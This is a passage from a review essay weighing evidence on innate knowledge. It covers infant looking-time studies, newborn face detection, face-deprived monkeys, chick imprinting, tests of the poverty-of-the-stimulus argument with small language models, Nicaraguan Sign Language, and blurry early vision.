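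The broadest test of the method so far is a preregistered meta-analysis by Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*. It pools 76 published and unpublished studies of physical and psychological reasoning, with 1,899 babies aged 3 to 12 months. The researchers conclude that babies look longer at visually new displays and, independently, at conceptually new events. The critics are therefore right that visual novelty affects looking times, but it doesn't account for everything attributed to expectations. Any flaws the pooled studies share would also affect the meta-analysis.

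### Which claims are best supported?

From the strongest to the weakest, the main claims rank roughly like this:

| Claim | State of the evidence | Large multi-laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects persist and are solid | Different methods agree, including reaching and research on chicks | None |
| Disoriented toddlers use the shape of a room to find their way | Several laboratories and many animal species agree | None |
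| Babies notice when one of a few hidden objects is missing | The pooled effect is small but probably real | None |
| Babies tell large numbers apart approximately | Many positive studies, but most are small | None |
| Babies expect others to pursue goals | Many looking-time studies | Only pilot studies, with toddlers |
| Infants understand false beliefs | Important tasks have failed to replicate | Toddlers failed a simpler test of knowledge and ignorance |
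| Infants prefer helpers | The original hill result has failed to replicate | No preference in 37 laboratories |

Spelke's theory depends most on the top four claims, but none of them has been tested as rigorously as the hill experiment. They rank highest because different kinds of evidence support them. That agreement is valuable, but it doesn't show how large each effect is.

The early experiments in which disoriented toddlers ignored a coloured wall took place in a very small room. In 2002 Amy Learmonth, Lynn Nadel and Nora Newcombe found that toddlers did use the coloured wall in a larger room. Toddlers' sensitivity to the shape of a room is therefore better established than Spelke's idea that a separate system for shape alone controls their search.

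Research on infants' sense of large numbers has been influential but has had surprisingly little statistical scrutiny. In *Do infants have a sense of numerosity?*, Smyth and Ansari (2020) wrote that nobody had yet done a quantitative meta-analysis of this research. They used a p-curve, which examines the distribution of significant p-values. If an effect is real, very small values should outnumber those just below .05. A p-curve can show whether a set of findings contains a real effect, but not whether the babies responded to number or to something that changes with it, such as the total area of the dots.

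## Is face recognition inherited or learned?

The two accounts can be compared unusually directly for faces, because psychologists can test babies minutes after birth and neuroscientists can raise monkeys that never see a face. If evolution supplied only a crude detector, newborns should turn towards faces, but the cortical areas that recognise faces should need experience of faces to develop.

### What newborns follow

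Goren, Sarty and Wu tested 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes (*Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, 1975). The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a moving drawing of a face than to follow either of two scrambled faces or a blank. The delivery staff wore masks, so the babies had had very little chance to learn what a face looks like.

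Mark Johnson, Suzanne Dziurawiec, Hadyn Ellis and John Morton repeated the experiment in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* (1991). They tested 24 babies in their first hour of life. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, a scrambled face through 40 and a blank head shape through 21. So most of the effect came from having any pattern at all, and arranging the features as a face added less.

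In another experiment, they showed 41 newborns a face, three dark squares in the positions of the eyes and mouth, the same squares upside down, and a scrambled face. The babies followed the face further than the upside-down squares or the scrambled face. The upright squares didn't differ reliably from any of the others, so it isn't clear whether three blobs in the right places are enough.

A 1987 experiment by K. A. Kleiner suggests that newborns don't follow faces just because faces are easy for them to see. Any picture can be broken down into overlapping stripes of different widths, and newborns see broad, high-contrast stripes best. Kleiner made a pattern from the same stripes as a drawn face, each at the same contrast, but shifted them so that the face disappeared. If only visibility mattered, newborns should have looked at both equally, but they spent 69% of their looking time on the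 face.

Other general explanations remain, such as a preference for patterns with more detail in the upper half. The review *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (2015) describes a continuing dispute over whether newborns have a mechanism specific to faces. The answer may not matter much for the reward account, because most top-heavy patterns that come close to a baby are probably faces, so even a general bias would give the baby useful training examples.

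### A detector and a learner

Psychologists largely ignored the 1975 result, partly because one-month-olds had shown no preference for faces in other experiments. Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, explained the conflicting results by proposing two mechanisms. CONSPEC is an inborn detector that makes a baby turn towards face-like patterns. CONLERN is a system that learns what particular faces look like and need not be specialised for faces.

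They based this on two tasks that gave opposite results as babies grew older. In one, a motorised chair slowly turned the baby away from a picture, so the baby had to keep turning back to see it. Five-week-olds followed a face further than other patterns, but 10-week-olds and 19-week-olds did not. In the other task, the picture stayed directly in front of the baby. Here the five-week-olds had no preference, while the 10-week-olds looked longest at the face. By 19 weeks, most babies looked at the drawn face less than at the other patterns, although another experiment showed they preferred it again when its features moved.

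A single ability that grew or faded with age couldn't easily produce both patterns. Morton and Johnson concluded that the detector guides newborns' eyes, then loses its influence in the second month as the cortex takes control. They suggested that it lies in the superior colliculus or a similar structure below the cortex, but they inferred this from what was known about newborns' eye movements, not from recordings of the babies' brains. The looking task had only 14 or 15 babies in each age group. But *Face Perception During Early Infancy* used a standard method with newborns, six-week-olds and 12-week-olds, and reached similar conclusions about an early bias and a growing role for the cortex.

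The theory leaves open how the detector helps the learner. It might simply point the baby's eyes at faces, in which case CONLERN learns about faces because the baby sees so many of them. It might also send the cortex a "learn now" signal, or filter what reaches the learning system. Morton and Johnson thought the first was the simplest, but couldn't rule out the others. They thought it unlikely that the detector gradually becomes the adult recognition system, because performance should then improve steadily instead of dipping after a month.

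### Monkeys that never saw a face

Adult monkeys have face patches, small areas of visual cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. They appear in similar places in every animal, which could mean that the genome specifies them. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues tested this in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017) by raising three macaques whose carers always wore welders' masks to hide their faces. The carers played with them several times a day, and the animals could hear and smell other monkeys. Four control monkeys grew up with other monkeys.

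The team scanned the monkeys' brains with fMRI, which detects changes in the blood supply to active areas. By 200 days of age, the controls had stable face patches. The face-deprived monkeys responded to faces weakly and inconsistently, or not at all. But they had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, and their hand-selective areas averaged 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202 in the controls. General neglect or poor vision therefore can't explain the missing face patches.

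Arcaro and colleagues also recorded where the monkeys looked in 19 photographs that contained both faces and hands. All four controls looked more at faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at hands.

The researchers propose that face patches form in consistent places because monkeys look straight at faces. At birth, this part of the cortex already contains a map of the visual field, including a strip for the centre of gaze. Faces repeatedly activate that strip, while the surrounding scene activates areas that represent the edges of vision. Ordinary learning rules can then produce a face patch in the same place in each animal, although the genome specifies only the map.

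*Development of the macaque face-patch system* (2017) followed four normally raised infants and found that their face patches emerged gradually over the first five or six months. This makes it less plausible that the deprived monkeys were born with face patches that withered from disuse, as a nativist could argue. But withering is hard to rule out completely, since an inherited programme could also need visual input to finish building the patches. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (2024) reports that the deprived monkeys' face regions never reached normal strength, even after the monkeys began to see faces. That suggests a critical period, although the monkeys' long-established interest in hands might also have changed what they learned. Children can also have lasting difficulties with faces after cataract surgery restores their sight.

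An earlier experiment seems to contradict the gaze results. *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (Sugita, 2008) reported that the monkeys preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects before seeing a real face. They could also tell human faces apart as well as monkey faces.

| | Sugita | Arcaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deprived monkeys | 10: four for 6 months, four for 12 and two for 24 | 3, for about a year |
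| Measures | Looking preferences, and whether monkeys noticed a change of face | Brain scans, and gaze at photographs |
| Main comparison for looking | Faces and objects | Faces and hands |
| Result | A preference for faces | No normal face patches, and more looking at hands |

Arcaro and colleagues argue that the face preference in Sugita's deprived monkeys wasn't statistically significant. But the test they cite appears to compare three kinds of picture pairing with one another. If so, it shows that the preference was similar across the pairings, not that it was absent.

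The two sets of findings can be reconciled. A monkey could find faces more interesting than objects but less interesting than hands, especially if it has associated hands with food and play all its life. It could also use general object recognition to tell faces apart without face patches. Sugita then showed each monkey only human or only monkey faces for a month, and it became selectively good at telling apart faces of the species it had seen. A coarse initial bias followed by fast learning would explain this well.

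Arcaro and colleagues conclude that looking at faces isn't innate, but they may have tested too late to detect a newborn bias. To avoid giving the deprived monkeys experience with faces, they didn't show them any pictures of faces until 90 days of age. In human babies, the newborn bias has largely faded by six weeks, and macaques mature faster than humans. *Face processing in animal models* (2024) cites work with three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without faces as evidence that they do start with a coarse representation of faces. A bias that fades early doesn't fit Sugita's result so well, since his monkeys still preferred faces after at least six months. Either the bias lasts longer in some conditions, or the pictures attracted the monkeys for some other reason, such as novelty.

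The disagreement has since narrowed. In a 2018 letter, Livingstone, the senior researcher on the 2017 study, and her colleagues supported the idea that subcortical processes drive early looking at faces, but rejected an actual face template. The monkey data provide almost no support for a detailed cortical template and are much more compatible with a crude bias that works for a few weeks.

### Face regions in blind people and young babies

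People who have never seen can also have a brain area that responds most to faces, which is evidence against the idea that face patches depend on where the eyes point. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) scanned congenitally blind adults while they felt 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes. Part of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, responded most to the faces, in about the same place as the face area of sighted people.

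Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, found a similar preference with sounds. They trained congenitally blind adults to recognise faces using a device that turns images into sound, and the adults' fusiform gyrus responded more to the trained faces than to other kinds of image. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (2023) also reports responses in this region.

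These results mean that the theory of gaze and visual maps can't be the whole explanation, at least in humans. But they don't show that the face area contains inherited information about faces. Blind adults have touched faces and spent a lifetime talking to people, and Arbel's participants also had training. The region might inherit connections to areas that handle social information, then learn about whichever shapes matter socially. Those connections would be more specific than a generic learner needs but much less specific than an inherited picture of a face.

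Brain scans of babies limit how long any learning could have taken. Heather Kosakowski and colleagues (2022) scanned awake infants between about two and nine months old and found areas that responded selectively to faces, bodies and scenes. Rhodri Cusack's group at Trinity College Dublin later scanned more than 100 two-month-olds and found that patterns of activity in visual cortex already differed between everyday categories such as cats and trees.

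Two months is surprisingly early if human face areas develop on the same timetable as macaque face patches. But by then babies have had several weeks to learn from people's faces, which fill much of what they see. The Dublin study also can't show that specific categories are innate, because its pictures included shopping trolleys, and no plausible genome contains instructions for recognizing those. Cortex that can already separate such categories must have learned quickly or had a structure that made many categories easy to separate.

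Seungdae Baek and colleagues reported in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) that some units in an artificial image-recognition network responded selectively to faces when its weights were still random. A simple classifier could use these units to detect faces, but it had to learn from labelled pictures which responses indicated a face. The untrained network therefore contained features useful for detecting faces, but nothing that marked faces as important.

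Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained AlexNet, a network of the same type, after removing every picture containing a face from its training set. The network could still categorise faces and tell them apart without a significant loss, and it still developed face-selective units, although these were less selective than usual. This helps explain how Sugita's monkeys could distinguish faces they had never seen, and shows that face-selective cells, by themselves, are poor evidence of inherited knowledge about faces.

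### How a chick learns its mother

Imprinting is the best-understood case of an inherited bias that guides learning. In domestic chicks it works roughly like this:

1. An unlearned bias draws the chick towards anything with the rough appearance of an animal, such as a head and neck or a face-like arrangement of spots. The bias doesn't identify a particular hen, or even a particular species.
2. The chick approaches and follows whatever attracts it, and so sees it from many angles and distances.
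3. For the first few days after hatching, a region of the chick's forebrain stores the colour and shape of the object it is following. This window stays open longer if the chick has nothing suitable to look at.
4. Once the chick has learned one object well, it prefers that object and begins to avoid strange ones. It then gets little chance to imprint on anything else, so the learning itself helps to close the window.

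In nature, chicks nearly always imprint on their mother, but in a laboratory, a chick that sees only a red box will imprint on the box. Gabriel Horn, Johnson and their colleagues showed that the bias towards hen-like objects and the learning depend on different parts of the brain. When they destroyed the forebrain region used for the learning, chicks could no longer learn to recognise a particular object, but they still preferred a stuffed hen to a box. This is much more direct evidence for two mechanisms than anyone has from human babies, and it inspired Morton and Johnson's theory.

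*The Evolution of Social Orienting* (2011) tested newly hatched chicks and human newborns with the same face-like pictures to see whether they share a bias. The similarity may be very old. *Face detection mechanisms* (2024) notes that tortoise hatchlings also prefer face-like patterns. Tortoises get no care from their parents, so the bias may not have evolved to help young animals learn who looks after them. Birds and mammals could still have evolved to use an existing detector for that purpose.

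### Does the detector count as knowledge?

A crude face detector counts as a small piece of innate knowledge, and *The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder* (2024) uses "core knowledge" as another name for the information in CONSPEC. But Morton and Johnson point out that following a face doesn't require a newborn to have any idea what a face means, so the detector falls far short of Spelke's social system.

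The detector is also part of a training signal, and which description we choose matters only if the two predict different things. If faces are special only because the detector and later rewards make babies look at them, then anything else that gets as much attention should produce similar patches in the cortex. The large hand patches in the deprived monkeys support this. So does earlier work by Livingstone's group, in which young monkeys trained intensively on artificial symbols developed patches for them.

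But if the detector sends a "learn now" signal, attention alone shouldn't be enough. Researchers could test this by having carers wear masks with the eyes, nose and mouth rearranged so that they don't trigger the detector, and rewarding the monkeys for looking at the masks as often as normal monkeys look at faces. If the monkeys developed patches for the rearranged faces that were as large and appeared as early as normal face patches, that would mean the detector only directs attention. Slower or weaker learning would mean either that the detector also selects what the cortex learns from, or that the cortex itself has an inherited preference for the normal arrangement. To help separate those two possibilities, researchers could record from the superior colliculus, and temporarily silence it in other monkeys while they learn normal faces.

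## Does learning a language require innate grammar?

A crude detector can turn a baby's eyes towards faces, and the baby can then learn what faces look like by seeing them. The rules of grammar are less obvious from speech, and few parents could explain them. The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children must therefore inherit part of their grammar. This is the most famous argument for innate knowledge.

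### The poverty of the stimulus

Linguists call it the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set it out in steps that amount to this:

1. A child has to find the right rule among many possible ones.
2. The speech that the child hears is limited and noisy, and it fits many wrong rules too.
3. Children reliably arrive at the right rule anyway.
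4. It isn't obvious how a learner without any bias specific to language could do this.
5. Children must therefore have inborn biases that are specific to language.

Chomsky's standard example is the English yes/no question. Speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child who hears such questions could conclude that speakers move the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "is" or "can") or that they move the main clause's auxiliary, because both rules produce "Is the dog hungry?"

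The rules give different questions for "The dog that is barking is hungry". A child who moves the first auxiliary will say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", while one who moves the main auxiliary will say "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" The wrong rule looks simpler because the child only has to scan the words from left to right. The right one requires the child to treat "the dog that is barking" as a single unit and skip over it.

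One correct question of this kind would rule out the left-to-right rule, but they are rare. Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated in 2002 that they make up less than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children. Yang and colleagues found 0.22% in a broader collection of speech and simple texts. If sentences average ten words, that would still give a child about 2,200 examples in 10 million words. So the evidence exists, and the argument depends on whether a general learner could use it.

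The third step has good support. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had three- to five-year-olds ask a Jabba the Hutt doll questions like these. The children often repeated the auxiliary ("Is the dog that is barking is hungry?") but never used the left-to-right rule. In 2008, however, Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine recorded a few left-to-right errors. Children seem to avoid the wrong rule almost always, but the exceptions count slightly against the idea that they can't consider it.

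### What would universal grammar contain?

Chomsky's name for the inborn part is universal grammar. In the 1980s he described it as a rich set of principles with a number of switches, such as whether verbs come before their objects, as in English, or after them, as in Japanese. He has since reduced it a great deal. Its core is now a single operation, Merge, which combines two items into a set:

Merge(X, Y) = {X, Y}

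Merging "the" and "dog" gives {the, dog}, and merging that set with "see" gives {see, {the, dog}}. Because each result can be merged again, a speaker can build sentences of any length. These sets have no left-to-right order, so a rule that works on them can't refer to the first auxiliary in a sentence. If children's grammar consists of such rules, they never have to reject the left-to-right rule.

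Merge is small enough to fit easily in the genome, and evolution could plausibly have produced it in a short time. But it explains less, since it doesn't account for how a child works out which sounds are words, which words are verbs, or what order a particular language puts them in. In 2017 Charles Yang, Chomsky and their colleagues accepted that children also need general statistical learning. Other linguists still think that universal grammar contains more detailed constraints. It is also debatable whether Merge is specific to language, since people group the steps of a plan into nested units too.

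### Language models with a child's share of words

Language models are a useful test of the fourth step because they learn by predicting words in text, and their builders don't program any grammar into them. But typical models train on far more words than any child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children need fewer than 100 million words, while large models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many.

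BabyLM is an annual competition, begun in 2023, to train the best language model on a limited number of words. One track allows 100 million words and another 10 million. Estimates of what children have heard by age five range from 6 to 60 million words, so the smaller limit is near the low end. The larger limit is roughly what a child has heard by age 12, according to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025).

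The comparison still favours the models because the rules now let a model go through its text ten times, while a child hears most sentences once. But a child can see what people are talking about and ask for things, which text-only models can't do.

BabyLM's main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model is right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score nearly 90%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports a best score of 86% for models trained on 100 million words, from the 2024 model GPT-BERT. For GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words, the paper gives 81% in one place and 71% in another.

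Scores in the 2026 competition have been no higher. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a best English score of 80.75% in early May, with about 100 million words of training text. With 10 million words, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) lists 71.66% in July for a version of GPT-BERT and 65.23% for GPT-2, an older, more ordinary design. Before 2025, entrants could train on the same text as many times as they liked, and more repetition helped, which probably explains part of the difference between earlier scores and these.

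BLiMP mostly tests grammar that any large sample of English will illustrate. Yang and colleagues built a harder test from four phenomena that linguists use in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. They also removed the sentences that directly demonstrate each rule from the training text, except at 100 million words. GPT-2 models chose the grammatical sentence this often:

| Phenomenon | Typical error | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million |
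|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% |
| Limits on moving question words | "Who did she thank Tom after meeting?" | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy thinks the girl likes himself" | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Contraction of "want to" | "Who do you wanna sneeze?" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% |

The last three rows count against the claim that children couldn't learn such rules from indirect evidence. But the models barely learned Chomsky's own example. More text didn't help, and putting the direct examples back made no consistent difference. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues got a similar result with two networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children. The networks favoured the correct auxiliary in only 26% and 15% of the questions that separate the two rules.

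Yang and colleagues tried to give language models the equivalent of an inborn preference for nested structure. They trained one model on nested brackets before training it on English, and used diagrams of sentence structure to guide another model's attention. Both changes improved the models' grammar in general, but neither consistently helped with the four difficult phenomena. Either the models lacked something else, or these changes were poor substitutes for what children inherit.

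### Putting a prior into the starting weights

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried a more general head start, in work that Nature Communications published in 2025. They began with a Bayesian learner, which judges a hypothesis h about data d by

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

P(d | h) measures how well the hypothesis h fits the data d. The prior, P(h), here favours rules with fewer parts. Such a learner needs few examples, but the method is too cumbersome for ordinary English.

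To transfer the prior to a neural network, McCoy and Griffiths used it to generate thousands of artificial languages. One might contain only strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab" and "aabb". In each of 25,000 rounds, they trained a copy of the network on one language, then adjusted the original's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. They then tested the network on 56 languages, giving it as few as 10 examples of each. The network also learned from a limited amount of real English, and did better than a standard network on recursion (placing one phrase inside another of the same kind).

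Researchers dispute how well this worked. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) retested one of the networks on the language of matching a's and b's. By the original measure, where 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.68 after 10 examples, 0.84 after 100 and 1 after 1,000. But this measure covers only the 25 most common strings. Even after 1,000 examples, the network couldn't tell where a string should end once it had more than 38 a's. The Bayesian learner had found the actual rule, which works for any length.

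Well and colleagues also found that further training made the network worse on strings it hadn't seen. They conclude that it has no Bayesian prior, only favourable starting weights that training can change for the worse. That seems right if a prior has to keep influencing the learner throughout training. But good starting weights are still a prior in the looser sense of a built-in bias, and evolution could have supplied them as inherited connections. The network's failure at 39 a's also does little to undermine it as a model of children, who would lose count much sooner.

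If children do start with a bias like this, it needn't be a grammar. The artificial languages contained no nouns, verbs or questions, and the network's initial bias toward simple patterns, including nested ones, could be useful outside language.

### Do language models refute Chomsky?

The psychologist Piantadosi argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024) that these models learn grammar without the innate principles Chomsky considers necessary. In an earlier manuscript, Piantadosi wrote that the models' success undermines "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" from Chomsky's school.

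Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) reply in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that children learn language from several orders of magnitude less data than language models do, and that Chomsky set out to explain how children learn from so little. They say that studying language models to learn about children is like studying aeroplanes to learn how birds fly.

Piantadosi is right to reject the strongest version of Chomsky's argument, that no amount of ordinary text could teach a general learner these rules. When Yang and colleagues gave their test to GPT-5.4, a recent commercial model, it scored above 90% on every part. But a model that needs trillions of words can't show that a child could learn the rules the same way from 30 million. Bazin and colleagues conclude that small models haven't refuted the argument, but that the models' failures don't prove universal grammar exists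 either. A network could need more data than a child for many reasons unrelated to grammar.

*How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), by Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, takes the middle position that language models learn real linguistic structure and can inform theories of language without replacing them. This seems the most sensible view, because researchers can change a model's training text or starting weights and see what happens, which they can't do with a child.

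### Languages that no child could learn

In 2023 Chomsky and two colleagues also objected in the New York Times that language models can learn impossible languages, whose rules no human language would use, as easily as real ones. If so, the models can't explain why human languages are so alike.

In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 models learn impossible languages as easily as English. They used BabyLM's 100 million words of English and made impossible versions of the text by shuffling or reversing the words in each sentence, or by putting a marker for singular or plural exactly four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the impossible versions, although the difference was small for some.

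Any learner that uses word order will struggle with random shuffling, so that result is weak evidence about human grammar. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes this objection and adds that the models easily learned several other impossible languages. The language that puts a marker four words after the verb is a better test, because its rule is regular but unlike any human one. But the linguist Tim Hunter pointed out in 2025 that Kallini's team compared it with a version that put the marker directly after the verb, which a learner could master without grouping words into phrases.

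Later experiments have mostly weakened the original conclusion. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that GPT-2 usually learns a real language better than altered versions of the same language, but that its results don't separate real from impossible languages overall. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also finds no stable boundary, and its models often did better on the impossible versions. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), however, supports the conclusion of Kallini's team. Chomsky was probably wrong that models learn all languages equally well, but the languages they learn more easily don't match his division between possible and impossible ones.

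It's also uncertain where the boundary lies for people. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian and Japanese, along with invented rules that depended on counting words. The volunteers learned both kinds, but activity in part of Broca's area, a region involved in language, increased as they mastered the real rules and not the invented ones. This suggests that the brain treats the two differently. However, the volunteers were adults who already had a language, and it would be unethical to run the experiment on a child by raising them with an impossible language.

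### Rewards for listening and talking

On the reward account, evolution made voices attractive and other people's responses rewarding, so babies seek out speech, practise making it, and want others to understand them. A general-purpose learning mechanism then picks up the grammar, largely by predicting what people will say.

Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu reported in 2003 that social interaction helps babies learn speech sounds. Nine-month-old American babies attended twelve 25-minute sessions in which Mandarin speakers read to and played with them. Afterwards the babies could distinguish two Mandarin sounds much better than babies who had heard only English in similar sessions. Other babies heard the same amount of Mandarin on video or audio recordings and showed no measurable learning.

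Kuhl calls this social gating, meaning that social interaction enables learning. The groups had only 16 babies each, so the result needs the same caution as other infant findings. It also doesn't show which part of the interaction matters, because a live speaker is more exciting than a screen but also looks at the toy she is naming and responds to the baby. In 2018 Sarah Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl let babies play Mandarin videos on a touchscreen. Babies who played them with another baby developed more mature brain responses to the sounds than babies who were alone. The other baby knew no Mandarin, so its presence probably helped by increasing motivation or alertness rather than by adding information.

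Social responses also change the sounds that babies make. Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West (2003) studied 30 eight-month-olds as they played near their mothers. Half of the mothers followed instructions to smile, move closer and touch the baby immediately after it made a sound. The others responded equally often, but at times taken from another baby's session. Only the babies who got prompt responses began to babble in more speech-like syllables. The mothers' responses were silent, so the babies weren't copying sounds. King and West had earlier found that female cowbirds, which don't sing, influence young males' songs by flicking their wings.

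These are good examples of rewards guiding learning, but they concern sounds, not grammar. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found in 1970 that parents' approval depended on whether a child's statement was true, not whether it was grammatical. Among the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, adults say very little directly to young children, yet the children learn the language. Frequent praise therefore can't be how children generally learn grammar.

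Attempts to teach small language models through rewards have also been disappointing. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), the best reward-trained model scored 56.36% on BLiMP, compared with 72.16% for the standard model. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, say that learning from a teacher model is not yet as effective as simply training on text. But these experiments didn't test the arrangement proposed in the reward account, in which a baby's rewards mainly determine what it listens to and practises, and it learns the details from prediction errors.

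### Children who created a grammar

Nicaraguan Sign Language is the hardest case for the reward account, because the children who developed it couldn't have learned all its grammar from others. Before the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua lived apart from one another and communicated with their hearing families through improvised gestures. In 1977 a special education school opened in Managua, and within a few years hundreds of deaf children were meeting there and at a vocational school. Their teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish, with little success. Among themselves, the children combined their gestures into a shared system, and younger children who arrived later turned it into a more systematic language.

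Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) documented one of the changes. They showed people a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans usually described this with one gesture that combined rolling and downward movement, and so did many of the first deaf students. Signers who arrived at the school later mostly made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Separate signs look less like the event, but a signer can reuse them in new combinations, as English speakers do with "roll" and "down".

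A learner that only copied the statistics of its input would have kept the combined gesture. A desire to communicate doesn't obviously explain the change either, because the older form was already understandable. Susan Goldin-Meadow has found similar creativity in deaf children who have no sign language. The gestures they invent at home follow a more consistent order than those their hearing mothers make, so something in the children must be adding structure.

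The regularity of language need not come from an innate universal grammar. In 2005 Carla Hudson Kam and Elissa Newport taught people an invented language in which a small word appeared unpredictably. Adults tended to reproduce the inconsistency, while children often turned it into a regular rule. Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith (2008) had adults learn made-up names for moving shapes, then taught each person's answers to the next. When the researchers also removed names that referred to more than one picture, the names gradually developed reusable parts for features such as colour and movement, without anyone designing them. Reusable parts are easier to remember, so imperfect memory can create structure as a language passes from person to person.

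But all of Kirby's participants already spoke a language and could have borrowed the idea of separate parts from it, which the deaf children couldn't do. Core knowledge is another possible explanation. If babies already represent objects, agents and places separately, as Spelke proposes, children may find it natural to give them separate signs. This innate knowledge would have an important effect on grammar, but it would be knowledge about the world rather than about grammar.

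### Which parts of the argument survive?

The first three steps hold up reasonably well. Children face a choice between rules, the most informative sentences are rare, and most children still learn the right rule by about age five. The fourth step has weakened, because small models can learn some of the disputed rules from indirect evidence. But yes/no questions remain a serious puzzle, because no model trained on a similar number of words has matched children on them.

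The fifth step doesn't follow. Children almost certainly inherit something that makes nested, reusable structure easy to learn, and the Nicaraguan children are the best evidence for it. But this could be a bias that also helps with planning and other kinds of thought, or a consequence of how children already represent events. Social rewards could explain why children seek out speech and practise it, but not why they prefer one grammatical rule to another. To explain that preference, the reward account needs a learner with more built-in structure than a standard language model has.

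## Does blurry early vision help the brain learn to see?

Both built-in structure and what a learner experiences first can make it prefer some patterns to others. Newborns see very poorly. Some researchers think this helps them, because a blurred, almost colourless view makes the brain learn about overall shapes before it has any detail to rely on. If so, evolution could have given children a useful bias just through the timing of the eye's growth.

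### What a newborn can see

A newborn's visual acuity, or sharpness of sight, is roughly 20/850, which means the baby can make out from 20 feet only what an adult with normal sight can make out from 850. Luisa Mayer and colleagues (1995) tested babies and young children with striped cards, and the average results convert to about 20/640 at one month, 20/105 at six months and 20/25 at four years. Vision starts out poor because the visual cortex and the cones, the light-sensitive cells used for detail and colour, are immature at birth.

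Contrast sensitivity measures how faint a pattern can be before a person stops seeing it. In tests based on where babies look, those in their first month need a contrast of roughly 20% to notice broad stripes, while adults can detect less than 1%. Babies score much better when their brain activity is recorded, so the figures depend on the method. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, combined measurements from birth to age 25 and concluded that contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity.

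Newborns also see little colour. Babies begin to tell red from green first, and blue from yellow four to eight weeks later. By three months they have the basic colour vision of an adult, although their sensitivity to slight differences in colour keeps improving for years.

### Children who skip the blurry stage

Nobody can give a newborn an adult's retina, but children who gain their sight late start seeing with nearly adult retinas. In 2005 the MIT neuroscientist Pawan Sinha launched Project Prakash, which finds and treats children in India with curable blindness. Many were born with dense cataracts in both eyes, which let through light but hardly any pattern. Surgeons replace the clouded lenses with artificial ones.

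The child's retina has matured by the time of the operation, so the child begins with sharper vision than a newborn's and with good colour vision, as MIT News explains in *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*. But these children's sight is still far from normal. In one group, acuity averaged 20/178 three or more years after surgery.

The lasting difficulties with faces after cataract surgery often involve configural processing, or telling faces apart by the spacing and arrangement of their features. The usual explanation is that these patients missed a critical period for learning about faces. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed that the difficulties arise because the patients' vision is too sharp when they first begin to see. A newborn can't see the edge of an eyelid, so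 its brain has to combine information from across the whole face. A child who can see the eyelid from the first day of sight may learn to rely on such details and never learn to process the face as a whole.

The researchers tested this by training the image-recognition network AlexNet on photographs of faces. The standard training was 250 passes through blurred photographs, then 250 through sharp ones. Other networks were trained in the reverse order, or on only one kind of photograph. The blur matched a visual acuity of about 20/600.

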